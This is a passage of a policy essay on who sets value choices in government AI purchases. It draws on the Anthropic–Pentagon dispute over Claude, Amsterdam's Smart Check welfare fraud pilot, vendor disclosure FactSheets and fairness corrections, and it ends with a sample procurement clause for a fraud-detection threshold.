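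The disputed term would not have removed the danger either. Anthropic's two bans were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Signing "any lawful use" would have removed those promises but left Claude's training unchanged. The government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The Pentagon could fairly reply that a company that objects to a use is more likely to train its next model to refuse it, but it had little evidence that Anthropic would do so beyond the company's stated views.

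On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings can be in effect at the same time. Similarly split preliminary rulings in April kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other agencies use Claude, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Defence contractors could also use it, though not in their Pentagon work.

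### From a dispute about limits to a dispute about risk

Who should limit the military's use of a model, whether a company, the Pentagon or Congress, has little to do with whether Anthropic is a dangerous supplier. A trustworthy vendor could still be the wrong body to make military policy, and one that accepts every lawful use could have terrible security.

On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted the term. Michael then argued in a memo that Anthropic met the definition of such a risk because, by insisting on restrictive terms, it "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat to national security during the talks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026),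 a law blog post, quotes the judges' April order as calling Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

The Pentagon had a practical reason to use supply-chain law. Other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed it from those products. Lin noted that Michael's memo never gave this reason, and that the ordinary rules on suspended companies also restrict subcontracting.

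Once the dispute was about supply-chain risk, the judges had to focus on words like "adversary" and "manipulate". Catholic moral theologians, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges helped file briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but the court could decide only whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. The majority concluded that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, so its ruling for the Pentagon did not settle whether a model should ever choose targets.

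Supply-chain law did offer a way to involve elected legislators, because § 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left out this information, and Congress did not ask for more.

### Who should set the limits

The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a weapons programme's budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or condition access to critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends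 sabotage. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception. An officer under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. And if one company may write its moral limits into a military contract, other companies may do the same, and their limits might forbid something most voters want.

This is a persuasive argument against letting vendors direct operations. But Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's right to decide how it fights doesn't by itself entitle it to a given company's help.

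A company can also have good reasons to refuse. Its engineers may know better than the buyer where a model fails, and people who think a use is wrong should not have to build a product for it. If the country can't do without the product, the Defense Production Act gives the government a way to argue openly for compelling the company to supply it. Hegseth raised the possibility of using that act, then chose a law that treats the supplier as a threat.

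But a company's refusal protects the public less than it may seem to. Anthropic's ban would not stop the Pentagon from watching Americans with another vendor's model. The company had already given up most of its restrictions during the talks, and it could give up the last two without voters' consent. A company's refusal also affects the government more when few others make comparable models and contractors have already built its model into their systems.

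Legislation would avoid many of these problems. Congress could define mass surveillance, decide how much human control a weapon needs, and apply the same limits to every vendor. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" would then include those limits automatically. People who disliked the result would know which legislators were responsible. This seems to be the most legitimate of the three approaches for setting lasting limits on such serious uses.

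It is also slow, and Congress might pass a law so vague that contract lawyers end up deciding anyway, much as the EU's AI Act leaves vendors to judge what risk is "acceptable". In the meantime, it would be reasonable to let a company decline and let the government buy elsewhere, which is roughly what Lin's ruling would allow. The Pentagon would still have to deal with Claude inside other contractors' products, at some cost.

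### A public quarrel with no one to settle it

The Pentagon did not relabel this value choice as technical the way San Diego did with its streetlights. It was a value choice because people who agree about what Claude can do could still disagree about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The formal designation described the matter as one of security, but that did not hide the choice. Trump and Hegseth both announced on social media that the fight was about who controls the military, and Congress could have taken up the question at any time.

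The dispute was public, but it was not a deliberation, which also requires people who are entitled to make the choice, and answerable for it, to weigh the reasons on each side. Amodei and Michael exchanged reasons for three months, but Amodei does not answer to voters, and from 9 January Hegseth's directive settled the main point for Michael. Journalists and the people who wrote the court briefs could only give reasons, and the judges could rule only on whether the designation was lawful.

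Hegseth is the best candidate for an official who deliberated over the choice. He had the authority, he answers to an elected president, and he publicly argued that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives," should control the armed forces. That is a serious reason, but it concerns who should choose and doesn't help decide whether a model should search the records of millions of Americans or fire a weapon by itself. Parnell's statement suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted much of Anthropic's position on those uses if it had come from someone other than a vendor. But a spokesman's assurance is easier to withdraw than a rule, and the "any lawful use" term contains no such assurance.

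San Diego's dispute over streetlights eventually reached a council that could settle it. By mid-November 2026, the lawsuits over Claude had led to two judgments and a request for a rehearing. Even if Anthropic wins that rehearing, the court can only strike down the exclusion, and the Pentagon could keep using other companies' models under "any lawful use" terms.

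## What brings the choices back into deliberation

The dispute over Claude became public because a vendor refused a contract term and the government reacted loudly. In most purchases nobody refuses anything, so a public body that wants its value choices debated has to arrange the debate itself. It can do this before it buys, while it compares vendors, or once the system is in use.

### Assessing the impact first

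Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire about what the system does and whom it might harm, with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the requirements it must meet. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that departments have bought as well as those they built, and systems that only support an official's decision. A significant change to a system requires a new assessment.

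Questions like these would have made the imaginary city's head of benefits write down what happens to a household after it is wrongly flagged, and a tenants' group could have read the answer. But Canada requires the questionnaire only before a system goes into production, so a department can comply by filling it in after signing the contract, when it has already lost most of its bargaining power.

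Departments were slow to complete the assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that the only one submitted came from the Treasury Board itself, and that the defence department had failed to do one. By August 2024 departments had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. That seems few for a national government, but without a full list of systems it is hard to say how many were due. The government has since started a register of its AI systems. The OECD describes it as an early version compiled from existing sources, including the assessments, so a system that nobody assessed could also be missing from the register.

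These counts don't show whether an assessment ever changed a decision. Mulligan and Bamberger have older evidence on this from the United States, where federal agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of new information systems since 2002. Two departments adopted radio-frequency identification chips under the same law. The Department of Homeland Security did so responsibly, in their view, while the State Department's assessment didn't cover the technical details, the risks or the alternatives. They conclude that assessments need expert staff and need to be published. Publishing them also lets outsiders dispute which questions are technical.

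### Asking councils and residents

An ordinance like San Diego's requires a council vote on surveillance technology whatever its price, so it also covers cheap or donated systems that would fall below a spending limit. San Diego's second round of streetlights suggests that such a vote can be more than a formality. The weakness of this approach is that the definition of surveillance might not cover a tool that ranks benefit claims or an assistant that summarises letters. Oakland and Santa Clara also require impact assessments for surveillance technology, but Mulligan and Bamberger note that neither city's rules provide for new expert staff to carry them out.

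Residents can also help to write the specification. Davies's *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement* uses the example of social workers' case notes. While the notes are on paper, a family or a social worker can suggest a change and the office can adopt it. Once software controls the workflow, the change may have to go through the manager of the technology contract, so the best time to ask families is before the purchase. The argument is sensible, but Davies doesn't report any purchases that public participation improved.

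Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, asked 28 Montréal residents to rate and rank pictures of streets, with some discussion in small groups. Structured discussion brought the residents closer together on some criteria but did not end their disagreements. They agreed more about certain visible features than about whether a street was inclusive.

Mushkani also spent two years with 30 community organisations collecting preferences about images of public spaces, then used these preferences to adjust an image generator. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The consultation evidently improved the model by residents' standards, but more than half the judgements gave its developers no direction. A council that consults residents about an error threshold should expect to decide part of the matter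 itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on Smart Check, a fraud-detection system that its welfare department began designing in 2019, after scandals over other such systems in the Netherlands. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project, drawing on interviews, city documents and several versions of the model.

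Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to make the first selection so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff chose a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

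In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Over three meetings its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But they still wanted the project stopped, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead.

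The city also had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show why this mattered:

| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| As a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
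| As a share of those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first two measures and Dutch applicants worse on the third, where flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose the first measure, reasoning that unwarranted investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal share of them. The city gave a reason for this value choice, but members of the elected city council did not yet know about the project.

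In a test on recent applications, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also ran the test on its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. This nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure but widened the gap on the third measure. It also increased the difference between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants.

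City councillors heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

During the pilot the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying which applications needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

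Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's methodology says the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, which would leave only earlier figures for comparison.

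In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The project manager had wanted another 12 months. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What debate changed in Amsterdam

The Participation Council changed the model's inputs but could not stop the project. The city dropped it 20 months after the committee's letter, once the pilot had gone badly. The tests produced the bad results, and political scrutiny made them hard to ignore. Rotterdam also had a bias test but never ran it. Amsterdam had publicly promised to check for bias, and Groot Wassink later said that other parties "would have rightly criticized" him for a biased algorithm.

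Debate could not reconcile the three measures of bias, and nobody on either side foresaw which groups the pilot would disadvantage. Debate also did little to address the process that Smart Check was supposed to replace. Caseworkers went back to choosing applications themselves, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

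The advocates were mainly concerned about the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients must complete and the city's distrust of them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Officials had been working on fraud detection for two years before anyone consulted the Participation Council. National law also limited the options, since the city says the law requires municipalities to punish people.

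Smart Check was also unusually easy to debate because the city had built it. A vendor might have refused to drop a variable or reweight its data, and probably would not have given journalists the model.

### Asking vendors to disclose

A buyer can ask vendors to describe their systems before choosing one. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly US public bodies, publishes an AI FactSheet for this purpose. The FactSheet's 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data, performance and oversight.

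In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantive disclosure. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. 21 FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

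The results vendors did give were hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. None had used a publicly available dataset. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time to write a report.

Vendors had understandable reasons for saying little. One feared that competitors would get the answers through public-records requests, and another described its methods as "our edge". Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data that company had used. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Some buyers were content with limited answers. A finance specialist in one city cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

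The 39 FactSheets are a small share of those in use, since hundreds of vendors have filled one in. The scorers were experts, so ordinary purchasing staff might find the answers even less informative. The study didn't test whether buyers who read a FactSheet chose better products. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits or trials for evidence. For example, if a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the buyer can ask who reviews the cases and how long they spend on each one.

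### Audits and registers

After the purchase, a buyer can check the system directly if the contract grants audit rights, but these rights are often weaker than they look. *Fairness Theatre* cites earlier research in which technical complexity and uncooperative vendors made such rights practically useless.

Amsterdam's work with the journalists suggests a better arrangement. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, city staff ran them, and the city returned only totals. The results covered characteristics such as gender, citizenship and parenthood, before and after the reweighting. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of them. A contract could require a vendor to run the buyer's tests in the same way, though a vendor would have more reason than Amsterdam to distort the results.

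A public register shows residents which systems their government uses. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch register before the pilot. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, as the automatic translation titles the entry, lists the system as out of use and was last changed in September 2025. It still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and that it selects applications better than staff do. It doesn't include the pilot's results. A resident who read only the register would think the city had given up a fair and effective tool. Registers need a field for outcomes and someone to keep them up to date.

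### Settings that people can see

Mulligan and Bamberger want designers to build "contestable" systems, which show users the settings that involve value choices and let them question or adjust the results. Their example is HunchLab, a predictive policing program that lets each community decide how much more it matters to prevent a murder than a burglary. They want Amazon's Rekognition to display its confidence threshold prominently, so that staff have to choose one instead of inheriting the default. They also suggest simulations in which residents could try different measures of fairness and see who gains or loses.

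Showing people the settings is not enough if they stop checking the results. In research that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, radiologists looked closely at scans software had marked as possible cancer and caught many of the false alarms. They rarely looked closely at scans it had marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers the software had missed. One remedy from research on automation is to hand the task back to people from time to time. In a benefits office, investigators could regularly choose some claims without the list.

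This research comes largely from other fields, and Mulligan and Bamberger don't report trials of contestable systems in public agencies. Making a setting visible also doesn't determine who may change it. If each investigator in the imaginary city could move the threshold, two identical households might be treated differently depending on who was on duty. The city would do better to let investigators see the threshold and object to it, but leave the decision to the council.

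### Correcting a model from outside

A buyer that can't change a vendor's model can still adjust the model's predictions. *Fairness Theatre* tests whether this makes an early warning system fairer. Colleges use such systems to predict which students won't finish, so that advisers can offer them help. A wrong prediction either wastes an adviser's time on a student who was doing well or keeps a struggling student off the adviser's list.

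The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and then treated it as something they couldn't alter. They applied six published correction methods to its predictions for 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of the training data. Three of the results show what can go wrong:

| Aim of the correction | Effect on the measure | Effect on students |
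|---|---|---|
| Recognise successful men and women equally often | Gap fell from 3.5 to 0.3 percentage points | The share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men |
| Predict success for an equal share of men and women | Shares became 48% and 49% | Advisers would have to contact about half of all students |
| Remove bias between domestic and international students | Gap in predicted success grew from 16 to 20 points | The share of struggling international students missed rose from 56% to 77% |

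The first two corrections worked as intended, and a dashboard would have shown an improvement. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", meaning the measure improves while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse.

The third correction failed because the researchers' version of the method treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. Setting the method to favour domestic students instead changed nothing. A different method with the same setting cut the gap to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44% to 50%.

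It isn't obvious which group needed the correction. A student predicted to succeed avoids the stigma of being flagged but isn't offered help. The college would have to decide whether the stigma or the help matters more, but the code had determined the answer by counting students.

The exact percentages may not apply to a real vendor's product, because the study used one college and a replica, but the direction of the results is more likely to hold. Someone who can only adjust a model's predictions mostly moves mistakes from some people to others, so the college still has to decide who should bear them.

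### What the remedies cost

Consultation takes time, but the Participation Council was involved for only about six months of Amsterdam's four years, and building and testing took up much of the rest. Delay also harms people if the new system would have been better than the old one. Amsterdam's new system wasn't better, but nobody knew that until the pilot.

An impact assessment can itself become a technical label. Smart Check's register entry lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide, and such a list can reassure a council as easily as a certificate of compliance can. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured the political questions, such as whether profiling is justified at all, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox". One page that states the choice and the number of people it affects is more useful to the council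 than a note that the assessment is complete.

A small town has no data scientists to run Amsterdam's tests. It could follow the steps in IEEE 3119-2025 but would still need someone to do the work. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that public bodies share what they have learned from earlier purchases, and Mulligan and Bamberger proposed a central team of experts to serve many agencies. A county could test a product once for all its towns. Each town would still need to choose its own threshold, but it could do that in an evening if it had the county's figures. Mulligan and Bamberger's test for which choices need reasons would keep most other settings off the agenda.

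### Rewriting "accuracy of at least 90%"

Suppose the imaginary city's request for proposals asks for "accuracy of at least 90%", and that 400 of its 20,000 households are committing fraud. Over a year, the same tool could run at any of these settings. (The figures are invented.)

| Setting | Frauds found | Honest households flagged | Accuracy | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 300 | 97.5% | 3 |
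| Middle | 300 | 900 | 95.0% | 6 |
| Loose | 340 | 1,660 | 91.4% | 10 |

The strict, middle and loose settings all meet the requirement, so whoever sets up the software chooses between them. Moving from strict to middle flags six more honest households for each extra fraud found, and moving from middle to loose flags 19 more.

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest turning a principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clause can set a minimum, give points for comparing bids, or state a condition for accepting the product. They haven't tested the approach, but it suits this problem. A statistician first shows the council the three settings. Suppose the council votes for the strict one, because it is unwilling to investigate six more honest households for each extra fraud. The specification could then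 read:

| Part | Wording | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | At the city's threshold, the tool must flag no more than 300 honest households a year and find at least half of all fraud. The council chose these limits knowing that a looser setting would find about 100 more frauds and flag about 600 more honest households. | City council, by recorded vote |
| Definition | A household is honest unless an investigator finds that it knowingly gave false information. Mistakes by claimants or by the city do not count as fraud. | City council |
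| Comparing bids | A vendor earns up to 15 points for reporting every quarter what share of honest households the tool flags, by language and disability. | Head of benefits |
| Acceptance | The tool runs for three months before anyone acts on its flags. Staff check every flagged claim and an equal number of others against records the city already holds. | Head of benefits, on the statistician's figures |
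| Changes | Only the city may move the threshold. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any update that alters the ranking, and keeps the old version running while the city tests the new one. | Head of benefits, within the council's limits |
| Review | If the tool flags more than 75 honest households in a quarter, the head of benefits reports this at the next council meeting. | City council, which may change the limit or suspend the tool |

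The six investigators have enough time to carry out the acceptance test. At the strict setting, the tool would flag about 125 claims in three months, so staff would check about 250 in all, which is within the investigators' limit of 300. The test would give a reasonable estimate of how many honest households the tool flags.

It would be much less useful for measuring missed fraud. Only about 1% of the unflagged claims would be fraudulent, so a sample of 125 would probably contain one or two. To measure the catch rate accurately, the city would have to investigate thousands of randomly chosen households, nearly all of them honest, which is the harm the council voted to limit. The city can enforce the limit on wrongful flags strictly, but it should tell the council that "half of all fraud" is a rough estimate.
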